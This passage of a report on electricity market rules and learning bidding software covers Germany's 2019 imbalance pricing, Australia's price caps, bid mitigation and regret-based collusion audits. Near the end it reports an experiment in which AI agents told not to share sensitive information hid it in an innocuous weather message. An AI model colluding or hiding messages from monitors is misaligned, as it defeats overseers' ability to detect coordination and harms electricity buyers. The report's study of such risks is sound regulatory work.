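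On three days in June 2019, companies in Germany could save money by failing to supply power they owed. Each company that trades or supplies electricity there must match what it puts into the grid with what it takes out, in every 15-minute period. If it falls short, the transmission operators cover the shortfall from reserves and charge it the imbalance price.

That price is supposed to make a shortfall more expensive than buying the power, but in June 2019 it was too low. *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), an initial analysis by the operators, explains that the formula tied the price to average hourly prices on the exchange. On the days it covers, prices for individual 15-minute periods reached €1,300 per MWh while hourly prices stayed moderate. A surcharge applied once the operators had activated 80% of their reserves, but the calculation ignored emergency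 power from abroad and power the operators bought on the exchange.

Suppose a supplier was 25 MWh short in one 15-minute period and expected an imbalance price of €400 per MWh. Buying the power at €1,300 per MWh would have cost €32,500, while staying short would have cost €10,000. A trader with no power at all could have sold 25 MWh for €32,500, paid €10,000 for not delivering it, and kept €22,500. Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, later described the same incentive when it fined companies for such sales.

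On 6, 12 and 25 June, the grid needed more reserve power than the operators had set aside, according to the German government's answer to questions in parliament, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Bundesregierung, 2019). At the worst point, the operators activated about 7.5 GW. They also bought power on the exchange to support the grid, and afterwards called for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered it.

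The shortage in Germany arose because companies had not bought enough electricity, not because the country lacked power plants. On 25 June, another 7 GW of generation and flexible demand was still available on the market.

The operators and the government disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The operators attributed much of the imbalance on 6 and 12 June to errors in forecasting wind power during fast-moving storms. The government said that renewable forecast errors could not explain the imbalance on any of the three days. The evidence is clearest for 25 June, because the operators also found no large forecast errors that day and pointed to trading behaviour.

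Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five companies had failed to balance their accounts properly, and it objected to generation forecasts that included unavailable power. It also examined over 100 million trading and balancing records. Its *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) reports 21 trading situations in which offers gave misleading signals about supply, and proceedings against three companies.

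The operators responded by buying more reserves, including about 1 GW that they could call on within minutes. The regulator then approved a new formula for the imbalance price. Amprion's *Model description of the reBAP calculation* shows that the formula keeps this price at least 25% away from the exchange price when the system is out of balance by 500 MW or more.

None of these findings attributes the trades to learning software. But a program that compared the two prices could easily have chosen to stay short, even without market power or an agreement with anyone. Each additional company that stayed short made the shortage worse.

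Koch and Maskos point out that traders who adjust their positions to the expected imbalance can reduce the need for reserves. For example, a trader who expects a shortage can help by buying extra power, and will do so if the imbalance price is high enough. In June 2019, the imbalance price formula instead rewarded traders for adding to the shortage.

### How learning could change the loop

How learning affects these risks is mostly conjecture, but the earlier example shows why it could increase or reduce them. Suppose customers find out the price only after they have used the power, so their software has to predict it. If the software predicts that the last price will repeat and the devices respond by 15 MW per dollar, the swings grow as before.

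Suppose the software learns gradually, moving its prediction only halfway towards the latest price. If it predicts a price $10 above normal, the devices cut 150 MW and the actual price is $15 below normal. The next prediction is halfway between the two, at $2.50 below normal. Each error is a quarter the size of the previous one, so the market soon settles. The software's owner also has a reason to want it to learn this way, because bad predictions cost the owner money.

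If the operator announces the price in advance, that reason disappears. The owner pays the announced price no matter how everyone else responds, so a full response is the most profitable. Trial and error would then favour the behaviour that makes the loop unstable.

Shared software could make the grid less stable by removing differences between devices. Suppose 1,000 batteries each stop charging 1 MW when the price passes a certain level. If those levels are spread evenly over a range of $200, the fleet responds by 5 MW per dollar, which is below the stable limit in the example. If the same model controls every battery and the range is only $20, the fleet responds by 50 MW per dollar, five times the limit. Australian batteries with the same provider rebid at close to the same times, which suggests that some of this variety has already been lost, although it does not show that those batteries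 have disturbed the grid.

Australian bidders could also create a loop through the operator's forecasts. Suppose a forecast shows a price of $150 at 6 p.m. and $200 at 7 p.m., and many bidders shift their batteries' output to 7 p.m. The next forecast shows a shortage at 6 p.m., so they shift it back. A learning bidder might discover that such forecasts tend to overshoot and profit by doing the opposite of the others, which would reduce the swings. But if most bidders learned this at once, they would all move to the other hour together.

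Unusual conditions are also a concern, because software that has learned from ordinary evenings may have little experience of a major plant failure or a price that stays at its cap for hours. In Lotfi and colleagues' household market, for example, the trial-and-error bidders kept repeating their old bids after prices changed. On a real grid, such a mistake would matter most if many devices made it at once.

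### What dispatch can contain

The loop depends on the operator not knowing how devices will respond. If the devices bid, the operator can include their response in its calculation. Suppose a cold evening adds 100 MW of demand to the earlier example, and devices have bid to use 15 MW less for each extra dollar. The operator can calculate that a $4 price rise is enough. The devices cut 60 MW, generators supply the other 40 MW, and the market avoids the series of swings that the same device response caused before.

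Dispatch also accounts for the limits of the transmission network. If a hundred large batteries in the same region all offer to discharge, the operator accepts only as much power as the lines can carry. This protects the grid even if the batteries use identical software and rely on the same bad forecast. For the same reason, Australian batteries that keep rebidding in response to forecasts are less dangerous than home devices that respond to a posted price. The batteries may cause erratic prices or run out of energy too early, but the operator still balances supply and demand with the bids it has at the time.

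This protection works only if participants deliver what they sold, and some German companies did not. It does not prevent sudden jumps in output within a trading interval, and it usually does not cover the small transformers and cables that serve a single neighbourhood.

Grid operators do not dispatch most home batteries and electric cars. The software in these devices responds directly to a tariff, and the operator sees the response only as a change in demand. The operator can schedule enough generation if it predicts that change well, but forecasts based on past demand will be unreliable if a software update changes the behaviour of half a million chargers overnight.

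Hirth describes an alternative in which the owner lets a retailer control the battery in exchange for a discount. The retailer can buy power for specific hours and charge the batteries then, so the batteries don't all respond to a posted price. This stops them from switching between equally cheap hours. If every house on a street signed such a contract, charging could still overload the local transformer, unless the retailer also had to stay within the limits of the local network.

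## Market rules that limit strategic bidding and protect reliability

System operators can stop an inflated bid from setting the price, and rule-makers can change how much a bidder gains from inflating its bids. Most electricity markets do some of both. Nearly all of these rules predate bidders that learn, which raises the question of how a program that tests them thousands of times would respond.

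### Replacing bids that are too high

Many US operators automatically replace bids from sellers that face too little competition, a practice called bid mitigation. A pivotal supplier test is one way to find such sellers. In the earlier example, the city needs 80 MW and the damaged line can bring in only 60 MW. The operator cannot meet demand without C, so C is pivotal.

Testing one seller at a time can miss a group that has market power. Suppose a city needs 100 MW from five local plants of 40 MW each, all with different owners. If one owner withholds its plant, the other four can still supply 160 MW. If three do, only 80 MW remains, so three owners could raise the price together. California's grid operator and PJM, which runs the largest US electricity market, therefore check whether the remaining suppliers could meet demand without the seller and its two largest rivals.

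These tests group plants by owner. If one provider bids for three of the five plants, it controls 120 MW and is pivotal on its own, but a single-supplier test would not detect this. An operator could group plants by provider if it knew which provider bid for each plant.

The operators in New York, New England and the Midwest use a conduct-and-impact test. They compare each bid with a reference level, an estimate of what the seller would bid under competition. Suppose C's reference level is its true cost of $80, both thresholds are $100, and C bids $500.

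1. The bid is $420 above the reference level, so it fails the conduct test.
2. The operator clears the market with C's bid and again with the reference level. The city price is $500 in the first case and $80 in the second, so the bid also fails the impact test.
3. The operator replaces the bid with $80.

If C bids $175, its bid passes. City buyers then pay $95 more per MWh for 80 MWh, or $7,600 more an hour. C receives $1,900 of this, and the rest adds to the surplus from the full line. A learning bidder could easily find the threshold, because its profit would rise with its bid until the bid crossed the threshold, then drop sharply. JPMorgan's traders did not need to search for the limit in California, where they bid the permitted maximum of twice the estimated cost for minimum output. A lower threshold would leave less room for a markup but would catch more honest bids.

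The NEM does not replace bids in this way. The AER finds that large participants are still pivotal at times, especially in Queensland and in the evening peak, but this finding does not change the price they receive.

### Reference levels that a bidder can raise

Some operators base reference levels on a plant's own accepted bids, often over the previous 90 days. Suppose C sells once a day and its last 90 accepted bids were all $80. If C then bids $100 above its reference level every day, and that level is a simple 90-day average, the level will reach about $250 after 90 days even though C's cost has not changed.

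Operators can slow this climb by counting only bids from competitive hours, when an inflated bid may lose the sale. But the average also leaves out rejected bids. If C bids $150 every day and the price gets that high on only ten competitive days, its reference level is still $150. C loses some profitable sales in the meantime, but once the line fills up it can bid $250 without failing the conduct test. A bidding program could find this strategy if it planned over several months, but scoring each day separately would count only the lost sales.

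A reference level based on fuel prices and plant efficiency avoids this problem, since a gas plant cannot raise it by bidding higher. Batteries have no fuel price, so their reference levels cannot be set this way.

### Limits on storage bids

When California's grid operator mitigates a battery's bid, it can replace it with a default bid. *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (Qin, Lestas and Xu, 2024) quotes the operator's manual, under which a storage bid should include the highest predicted price "corresponding to the storage duration of the resource". For a four-hour battery, this is the fourth-highest hourly price.

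Suppose the forecast prices for six hours are $60, $90, $200, $180, $120 and $100. A full four-hour battery would plan to sell in the four most expensive hours. If it sold an hour's worth of energy early, it would give up the $100 sale, so its opportunity cost is $100. A one-hour battery's opportunity cost would be $200.

This method can set the limit too low when prices are uncertain. In the earlier example of a battery with 1 MWh to sell at five, six or seven o'clock, the honest bid at five was $215, although later prices were expected to average only $175 and $180. A default based on those averages would be $180, or $198 with a 10% margin. If the price at five were $200, the operator would make the battery sell energy that was worth more later.

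Qin and colleagues prove that if prices have no upper limit, an honest storage bid has no upper limit either, even when the average price forecast stays the same. A battery can skip low prices and sell at high ones, so a wider range of possible prices makes its energy more valuable. In a simulation based on New England, widening the range raised bids from $10 to $800 per MWh.

A price cap makes the honest bid finite. Suppose wear costs c per MWh, prices stay between a floor F and a cap P, the average forecast is μ in each of the n remaining intervals, and energy left at the end is worth nothing. Qin and colleagues' bound then simplifies to

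highest bid = c + (P − c) [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ], where α = (μ − F) / (P − F)

The bid is highest when the forecast puts every price at either the floor or the cap. α is then the chance that the price hits the cap in one interval, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that it does so at least once. With no wear, a floor of zero, a cap of $1,000 and an average forecast of $50, the bounds are as follows.

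| Intervals remaining | Highest honest bid per MWh |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50 |
| 12 | $460 |
| 48 | $915 |

The bound is about $9,900 with only an hour left, given the NEM's price limits of −$1,000 and $23,200 and an average forecast of $100. A regulator could use it to reject an absurd bid but not to detect an ordinary markup. A provider could also justify higher bids by widening its forecast range without changing the average, so a regulator would have to check the whole range against actual prices.

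Qin and colleagues conclude that storage is an honest participant. But they assume that the battery has no market power, so their work shows that high bids can be honest without establishing whether high bids in real markets are. They also find that withholding energy can reduce total system costs when the battery's forecast reflects the real uncertainty. This result, from a 10 MW battery in a system with an average load of 13,000 MW, is a reason not to set storage limits too tightly, at least for small batteries.

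### Price caps

A price cap limits markups even when nobody can estimate a seller's cost. In the earlier model of equal firms, the markup is proportional to the gap between the cap and the firms' cost of $30, so cutting the cap from $1,030 to $330 would reduce every markup by 70%. For example, two firms using half their capacity would add $150 to the price instead of $500.

But the same cap reduces what a rarely used plant can earn. Suppose a plant costs $100,000 per MW a year to own and $200 per MWh to run. It can recover its annual cost in five hours at a price of $20,300, but needs 125 hours at $1,000. The NEM has no capacity market to make up the difference, which is one reason its cap is so high. According to WattClarity's *Energy ministers greenlight ESEM consultation package, with maiden tender targeted for 2027*, the $23,200 cap for 2026–27 is the second of three planned increases.

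A second limit applies when prices stay high. AEMO adds up the spot prices of the previous seven days, and if the total passes a threshold, a much lower administered price cap takes effect. Energy-Storage.news' *New South Wales electricity prices hit AU$20,300/MWh cap* gives the threshold for 2025–26 as $1,823,600. Prices would reach it if they averaged about $905 over the week's 2,016 intervals, or if they spent seven and a half hours at that year's market cap.

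A learning bidder that knew the running total could raise prices until the total approached the threshold, then reduce its bids so that the lower cap did not take effect. The market cap may also help sellers coordinate by giving them an obvious price to aim for. AEMC staff cite a study of US credit card companies whose prices tended to drift towards a legal ceiling, even though competition should have kept them below it.

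The lower cap can also apply to reserves. AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) describes administered pricing in South Australia after nine days of high prices in one very fast reserve service. Two companies, Neoen and AGL Energy, set all the high prices, and rebidding contributed to them.

### When a price cap drove generators out

In June 2022, the administered cap was $300 per MWh. The Australian Energy Council (2022), an industry body, points out that the cap had not changed since 2008, even for inflation, and was designed for short heatwaves. Fuel had since become much more expensive. AER's *State of the energy market 2022* (2022) reports that some coal plants buying fuel at the prices of the time needed over $300 per MWh to break even, and gas plants around $400.

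Generators responded before the cap applied. AEMO's *June 2022 series of events and reports* describes noticeable changes in bidding on Friday 10 June, as the running total approached the threshold in some regions. That day, generators withdrew so much capacity that reserves ran low and AEMO had to order plants to run. Queensland passed the threshold on Sunday evening. WattClarity's *Market Suspension* records that New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria followed on Monday.

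A gas plant that cost $400 per MWh to run would have lost $100 on every MWh it sold at the cap. Its owner could claim compensation, but several companies said the process was unclear. More plants withdrew, and on 15 June AEMO suspended the market in every region for the first time. It lifted the suspension on 24 June.

In June 2022, AEMO maintained supply by issuing direct orders. AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023) counts around 500 interventions. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) records no loss of supply to customers, but the power system was outside its secure operating limits for more than 30 minutes. Retailers had to pay most of the compensation. Energy Consumers Australia (2022) concluded that the price cap had not reduced prices.

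AEMC's *Amending the administered price cap* (2022) doubled the cap to $600 per MWh from December. It estimated that 3,500 to 5,900 MW of capacity had running costs between the old and new caps. Pacific Energy, a trading company, objected that compensating a few expensive plants would be cheaper than letting them set the price for everyone. A hypothetical case supports this. If buyers need 20,000 MWh and 1,000 MWh of it costs $400 per MWh to produce, raising the price from $300 to $400 costs them $2 million, while compensation costs $100,000. The AEMC replied that retailers cannot insure themselves against compensation costs, and that running the grid by direct orders is itself dangerous. By then, participants had claimed $205 million from AEMO.

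A low cap also removes the price differences that battery operators use to ration energy. If the price is $300 at both five and seven o'clock, a battery earns nothing extra by saving energy for seven, even if the shortage will be worse then. It would also lose money by charging at $300 and selling at $300, since some energy is lost in storage. For this reason, the AEMC expected a higher cap to help batteries and pumped hydro.

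AEMO suspended the New South Wales market again on 23 March 2026. WattClarity reports that the cause this time was a fault in the system that exchanges measurements and instructions with power plants, and that AEMO applied suspension pricing. AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022) explains that suspension prices come from earlier weeks' prices and cannot exceed the administered cap.

Under these prices, a bidder cannot raise the price by withholding supply, because AEMO has already published it. But a plant whose costs exceed the published price still has a reason to withdraw, and a battery may save its energy for the hour with the highest published price even if the grid needs it sooner. AEMO may also stop monitoring whether plants follow their dispatch instructions, according to its *Guide to Market Suspension in the NEM*. Bidding software trained only on normal days would not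 have encountered these conditions.

### Forward contracts

Forward contracts reduce the markup that maximizes a seller's profit, so they can lower bids without a price cap. *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) explains why competing firms would sign such contracts even though doing so reduces their joint profits.

Suppose two firms choose how much to sell. The price would be $90 above their cost if they sold nothing, and would fall by $1 for each MWh they sold.

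| Forward sales before the spot market | Price above cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $30 | $900 | $900 |
| Only firm 1, 22.5 MWh | $22.50 | $1,013 | $506 |
| Both firms, 18 MWh each | $18 | $648 | $648 |

A firm that sells forward commits itself to producing more, so its rival produces less. Both firms want this advantage, and buyers benefit when both pursue it. The argument depends on each firm knowing how much its rival has sold forward, but many real contracts are private.

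The effect may also fade as contracts expire. The earlier condition for the most profitable markup was p − c = (q − x) / b, where x is the amount sold forward. Suppose each extra dollar on today's spot price adds r dollars, after discounting, to the price of the seller's next contracts for the same amount. The condition becomes

p − c = (q − x + rx) / b

Without contracts, the seller of 300 MWh in the earlier example added a markup of $30. With 240 MWh sold forward, it would add only $6, but if r is 0.5, the markup rises to $18. A learning bidder would need a long horizon to discover that the larger markup is profitable, because the reward comes only when the contracts renew.

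Contracts restrain an autobidder only if its measure of profit includes them. If the owner has sold 240 MWh forward but the software learns from spot revenue alone, it will add $30 to its offer. Forward purchases may even encourage manipulation. A trader that has bought 100 MWh forward, on top of the 300 MWh it generates, gains from a higher price on 400 MWh and would add $40. The AER plans to watch for manipulation across the spot and contract markets and has begun collecting data on participants' contracts.

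It also reports that trading on Australia's electricity futures exchange has reached record levels, but that a few energy companies account for most of the contract volume that energy companies report. In 2022, generators told the regulator that they were selling fewer contracts because of unreliable coal plants and uncertain fuel costs. The NEM Review, a government-commissioned panel, has proposed permanently requiring some firms to offer both buying and selling prices for key contracts. This would make contracts easier to get, but their prices could still follow a high spot price.

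### Publishing less information, or publishing it later

AEMC staff recommend that the market publish only the minimum needed for efficient bidding. A delay can weaken collusion because a rival cannot punish undercutting that it has not noticed. In the earlier example of two battery companies, each earns $10 when both hold back, $14 when it alone undercuts and $4 when both compete. If the rival takes L periods to notice and γ is the discount factor per period, undercutting does not pay when

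γᴸ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 4) = 0.4

With γ = 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 91 periods. That is three months for an owner who discounts by 1% a day, but only about seven and a half hours for a Q-learner that applies the same discount factor to each five-minute interval. Releasing bids the next day might therefore stop the Q-learner from colluding but not the owner.

Market participants can still get information about their rivals when bids are hidden. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulation, generators learned to punish undercutting from prices and their own results, without seeing rival bids. A provider with many customers can also see their bids and batteries regardless of what the operator publishes, so a ban on publication could give it an advantage over smaller competitors.

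Publishing less information can also lead honest bidders to make worse bids. After AEMO began publishing battery levels, Eschenbaum found many fewer intervals in which a battery could have improved its bid. Qin and colleagues suggest that better public information about price forecasts could reduce excessive storage bids. The NEM Review has asked what further market data should be public, which is in tension with the AEMC staff's advice. Outside researchers also need data, and the studies of Alberta and Australia both relied on published bids.

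A compromise is to publish regional totals promptly and individual figures later, as AEMO does with battery levels. In a region with only two large battery owners, however, each could work out the other's level by subtracting its own from the total. The AEMC staff also recommend making demand more responsive, which would make withholding less profitable because buyers would use less when a seller raised the price.

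### Paying for what the grid needs

In the German example from 2019, a higher imbalance price would have removed the reason to stay short. At 25% above the exchange price of €1,300 per MWh, staying 25 MWh short would have cost €40,625, compared with €32,500 for buying the power. The imbalance price has to be set against the exchange price for the same 15 minutes, since using an hourly average would again make staying short cheaper than buying.

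Such a price rewards bidders for correcting an expected imbalance, but many programs may correct the same one. If the grid is heading for a 500 MW shortage and ten programs each buy an extra 100 MW, it ends up with a 500 MW surplus. The programs lose money on that surplus, so they have a reason to respond less next time.

Australia's frequency performance payments, in force since June 2025, reward corrections over much shorter periods. Every few seconds, AEMO compares a plant's output with a steady path between its dispatch targets. If the frequency is below 50 hertz, a battery that is 5 MW above its path earns money because it is helping to raise the frequency, while a wind farm that is 10 MW below its path pays. If the frequency is above 50 hertz, the battery pays and the wind farm earns money.

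A bidder cannot earn these payments just by changing its bid, but a very large battery might manipulate the measurement. It could drop below its path for ten seconds to pull the frequency down, then rise above the path to restore it. If the formula used the exact frequency at each moment, the charge for causing the problem would roughly cancel the reward for fixing it. If the formula used a smoothed reading that lagged behind the actual frequency, the charge would be smaller and the reward larger, so the battery could profit by repeating the cycle. Designers should test any such formula against this strategy.

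Payments also cannot prevent unintentional mistakes. Two months after the scheme began, errors in a software vendor's output forecasts led to a frequency spike, according to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch*. A penalty gives the vendor's customers a reason to demand better forecasts, but it applies only after an error has affected the grid.

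For demand response, an operator could leave a random group of similar homes out of the event and use their average consumption as everyone's baseline. Because the baseline would not depend on a household's own past consumption, a household acting alone could do almost nothing to inflate it and raise its payment.

Software that controls many homes could still inflate the baseline. Suppose one provider controls 300 of the 1,000 homes in the comparison group. If the provider makes each of those 300 homes use an extra 0.5 kWh during the event, the baseline rises by 0.15 kWh. At £3 per kWh, the provider's 10,000 participating homes collect an extra £4,500, while the wasted electricity costs about £38 at 25p per kWh. To prevent this, the operator would have to compare each provider's customers with homes that the provider does not control.

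### Limits that apply whatever the bid

Physical limits, such as a cap on how quickly a battery changes its output, do not require predicting a bidder's strategy. A large battery can switch from charging at 500 MW to discharging at 500 MW almost instantly, changing the grid's balance by 1,000 MW. Spreading the switch evenly over five minutes limits the change to 200 MW a minute, whether the cause is a high price, a manipulative strategy or a software error. This ramp limit needs an exception for emergencies, when the grid may need the battery's full power within a second.

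British regulations from 2021 already require home car chargers to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes by default, though the driver can override it.

Bidders can exploit ramp limits if they choose the limits themselves. If a transmission line reaches its limit and the operator needs a 50 MW plant to shut down, the plant can keep selling power for most of an hour by claiming that it can reduce output by only 1 MW a minute. The NEM's rules therefore set a minimum ramp rate that generators must normally offer. The NEM also has a dispatch cap on wind and solar farms, which WattClarity describes as one-sided. It stops them from producing too much but not too little, and a shortfall lowers the grid's frequency.

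The NEM Review recommends that more price-responsive resources, including medium-sized batteries and groups of household devices, be either visible to the operator or under dispatch. Visibility would improve the operator's forecasts, but the operator could hold a fleet of batteries to the limits of the network only if the fleet were under dispatch.

### What each kind of rule does to a learning bidder

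These rules affect a learning bidder in three ways, and some do more than one.

| Effect | Rules | If the software finds a strategy nobody expected |
|---|---|---|
| Change the most profitable strategy | Forward contracts, imbalance prices, independent baselines, frequency performance payments, delayed publication | The rule may reward the new strategy |
| Cap the damage | Bid mitigation, storage bid limits, price caps, dispatch and ramp limits | The limit still holds, but it may also block useful behaviour |
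| Only detect a problem | Pivotal supplier tests without mitigation, comparison of storage bids with theoretical bounds | Someone has to notice and act |

VCG payments would belong in the first group, but the obstacles described earlier keep them out of power markets. Rules in this group are most attractive where the operator can measure what the grid needs, because software that seeks profit then also helps meet those needs. They are also the easiest to get wrong, as happened with Germany's imbalance formula.

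Limits on the damage a bidder can do are a better defence against unknown strategies, but a price cap below honest bidders' costs can lead them to withdraw supply. This happened in Australia in June 2022, when the administered price cap was below some generators' fuel costs. Ramp limits on batteries carry less of this risk, since a delay of a few minutes rarely costs an owner much. However, ramp limits don't prevent high prices, so they can complement bid mitigation but not replace it.

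## Testing, monitoring and legal duties for bidding agents

A price cap works the same way however a program chose its bid, but much of the law depends on what the bidder intended or whom it agreed with. A program that found a profitable strategy by trial and error may have no agreement with anyone and no intention that a court would recognise.

### Intent and agreement

FERC's anti-manipulation rule bans schemes that defraud the market, and FERC has to show that the bidder acted intentionally or recklessly. If learning software had arrived at JPMorgan's bidding strategy, its owner could truthfully have said that the software was only told to earn as much as possible.

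An owner's defence of ignorance weakens with time. On 22 September 2010, make-whole payments supplied 69% of the Huntington Beach unit's revenue. An owner might overlook one such day, but an owner who received similar reports every morning for three months and never asked about them could look reckless. A duty to monitor the software would therefore help investigators even if it prevented no bad bids, because owners would find it harder to plead ignorance.

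Competition law usually requires an agreement. Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, argues that Australia's cartel provisions would probably miss software that coordinates without communicating, because they apply to a contract, an arrangement or an understanding, and courts expect an understanding to involve a commitment. In one case, an employee of the petrol retailer Apco was on telephone calls in which competitors arranged prices, and the employee knew what the calls were for. The court still cleared Apco because it had not committed itself to the price increases. Software that only predicts that its rivals will keep prices high makes no commitment either, and it does not communicate with them.

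Courts also hesitate to infer an understanding when similar behaviour has an innocent explanation. Chan points out that there is always one for using bidding software, since owners have good commercial reasons to use it. In 2017, Australia's parliament added a ban on "concerted practices" to catch looser forms of coordination, but Chan expects courts to require communication under that ban too. The ban on misusing market power is no easier to apply, because courts had not treated a firm's decision to raise its own prices as a breach.

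British law has the same requirement, but it does not apply to market investigations. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the CMA can use such an investigation to remedy coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding. This is useful when nobody intended to collude, although an investigation changes how the market works in future and does not fine anyone for past conduct.

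The law is stronger where competitors share a software provider. According to the CMA, firms can break the law by exchanging sensitive information through that provider, even without an explicit agreement. A firm should make sure that rivals' confidential information does not influence its prices, even if the firm never sees that information. Fines can reach 10% of annual turnover, and the provider may be liable too.

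If a provider tries a cautious setting on two competitors' batteries and keeps it because both earn more, each owner's bids will depend partly on the other's results. In Britain, that might be illegal if the results were confidential and the owners could reasonably have expected the software to use them. Chan thinks that under Australian law, a cartel organised through an intermediary would still need some communication, at least with the intermediary. Battery owners communicate with their provider, but a court would have to decide whether buying software and choosing its settings is enough.

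Chan proposes three changes: owners should notify a regulator when they use bidding algorithms, the market should publish less about individual bids, and the law should define concerted practices to include coordination without communication. The new definition would be the hardest to apply, since a firm needs to know in advance whether its bid is lawful. Notification would be much simpler, and it could give regulators the list of providers that Eschenbaum had to piece together.

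### Duties that already apply

The European Union's energy law depends less on intent. REMIT, its regulation on the integrity of wholesale energy markets, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An authority has to prove intent only when it alleges an attempt at manipulation. If software sold power its owner could not deliver, the sale might therefore break the rule even if nobody had planned it.

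A 2024 revision of REMIT added duties for algorithmic trading, which it defines broadly enough to include simple optimisers as well as learning bidders. Firms must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and plan for failures. They must also tell their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that they trade by algorithm. The national regulator can then ask for a description of the strategy and its controls. These duties mainly address faulty orders and disorderly markets, so a program that learns to charge a profitable markup could comply with all of them.

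The EU's AI Act probably does not cover ordinary trading software. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, meaning AI that protects equipment or people. A program that only chooses bids protects neither, though an agent that also ran a battery's fire protection might qualify. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, and that those for listed uses, including safety components in electricity supply, now start on 2 December 2027.

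Australia regulates the bids themselves. Participants must give a reason for every rebid and must not make false or misleading bids. A bid counts as misleading if the participant did not genuinely intend to honour it, or had no reasonable basis for suggesting that it would keep to the bid unless conditions changed. Chan adds that a participant who rebids within 15 minutes of the trading interval must record the circumstances and reasons at the time.

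"Intention" is also hard to apply to software, but an investigator could run an experiment instead. Suppose software offers 50 MW at $30 in the morning and moves 20 MW to $300 at 5 pm, with a new price forecast recorded as the reason. The investigator could rerun the software with the original forecast. If it still moved the 20 MW, the new forecast was not the reason, and the morning bid was probably misleading.

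This test needs a saved copy of the software and its inputs, which a brief rebid reason does not provide. The AER could use its 2026 review of its rebidding guideline to say what automated bidders should keep. The NEM Review, led by the economist Tim Nelson, made a final recommendation on visibility and dispatch that would give the regulator bids or data from medium-sized batteries and household devices, about which it now knows little.

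### Auditing an agent's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test for collusion that doesn't require proof of intent or an agreement. A competitive seller should not keep passing up prices that would have earned it more, given what its rivals did. An auditor can therefore estimate the seller's regret, which is how much more profit it would have made with a better strategy, judged in hindsight.

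The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret. For each bid the software used, the auditor looks only at the rounds in which it used that bid and asks whether a different one would have done better:

R = (1/T) Σ over b of max over b′ of Σ [uₜ(b′) − uₜ(b)]

The inner sum covers the rounds in which the software bid b, uₜ is the profit in round t, and T is the total number of rounds. Looking at each bid separately matters because a seller may know something the auditor doesn't. If the seller bids $90 on hot evenings and $60 on mild ones, comparing its whole record with a single fixed bid could hide large missed profits on the hot evenings.

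In an electricity market, the audit could work as follows:

1. The provider hands over a log of the plant's bids and physical condition.
2. The auditor groups the intervals by the bid that the software chose.
3. For each group, the auditor clears the market again with other bids from this plant, leaving rivals' bids unchanged.
4. The auditor finds the best replacement for each bid and averages the missed profit over all intervals.
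5. Because the true cost is private, the auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
6. The software passes if that result is below a set limit, after an allowance for sampling error.

Clearing the market again is easier in electricity than in most industries because the system operator already has everyone's bids and the program that clears them. A shop's records, by contrast, do not show how much it would have sold at another price, so Hartline and colleagues estimate this from random variation in the seller's prices.

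Suppose two plants each have 100 MW of capacity and a running cost of $20 per MWh. Buyers need 100 MWh an hour. Both plants always bid $90, so each sells 50 MWh an hour, although either could have sold all 100 MWh by bidding $89.

| Cost the auditor assumes | Hourly profit at $90 | Hourly profit at $89 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $3,500 | $6,900 | $3,400 |
| $30 | $3,000 | $5,900 | $2,900 |
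| $60 | $1,500 | $2,900 | $1,400 |
| $88 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

If fuel prices rule out any cost above $30, the lowest plausible regret is $2,900 an hour and both plants fail, but both pass if the auditor has to accept a cost of $88. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs, and suggest accepting only cost claims within a reasonable range.

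Qin and colleagues' bound shows that this range is very wide for batteries. An auditor could narrow it by calculating the opportunity cost from the forecasts that the software stored before it bid. The auditor would also have to compare months of those forecasts with actual prices, because otherwise a provider could pass the audit by forecasting prices that are too high.

### What a pass does not certify

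A program can pass the audit and still cost buyers a great deal. In the earlier example, generator B has zero regret when it bids just under $80, because no other bid would earn it more. JPMorgan's bids for make-whole payments would also pass if the audit counted those payments as profit, because the bids were far more profitable than honest ones.

Some collusion would also pass the audit. In the turn-taking arrangement that Fabra describes for uniform-price auctions, neither firm can gain by unilaterally changing its bid, so neither has any regret. The audit is therefore weaker in a uniform-price electricity market than in the ordinary price competition Hartline and colleagues designed it for.

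A failure does not prove collusion either. Guadalupe Power Partners, the Texas firm that bid too high to sell much, would have failed badly. An audit can show only whether a bidder's record is consistent with a seller responding well to its rivals in its own interest. That is still useful where several owners share a provider. Eschenbaum used a similar measure but had to estimate the value of each battery's stored energy from public data. An auditor with the provider's own forecasts could tell whether the provider held back a battery's energy because it expected a higher price later or because the sale would have hurt its other customers.

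### Making conduct tests routine

A market monitor could run a simple version of this audit every month, because it already has the bids and can estimate costs, but it would need to plan for false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, the NEM's roughly 420 units would produce about 21 false alarms a month. Requiring a unit to fail two months in a row would reduce that to about one if the errors were independent. But a wrong cost estimate would probably recur, so the true number would be higher.

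The monitor could then ask the provider for logs only where a unit had failed repeatedly. The most informative next step would be a paired test, in which the auditor runs the provider's software for one battery with its usual data, then again without any data about the provider's other customers. If the bids changed, the software was using competitors' information. This test would be one way to carry out the independent checks that Tesla has said could increase confidence.

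For language models, the CMA also suggests testing how they respond to differently worded instructions and giving them explicit rules against collusion. Reading their messages may not be enough to detect it. In one experiment the CMA cites, AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. Agents in an electricity market might not even need messages, since Alberta's firms apparently used the final digits of their prices to signal to each other.

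### Testing before release

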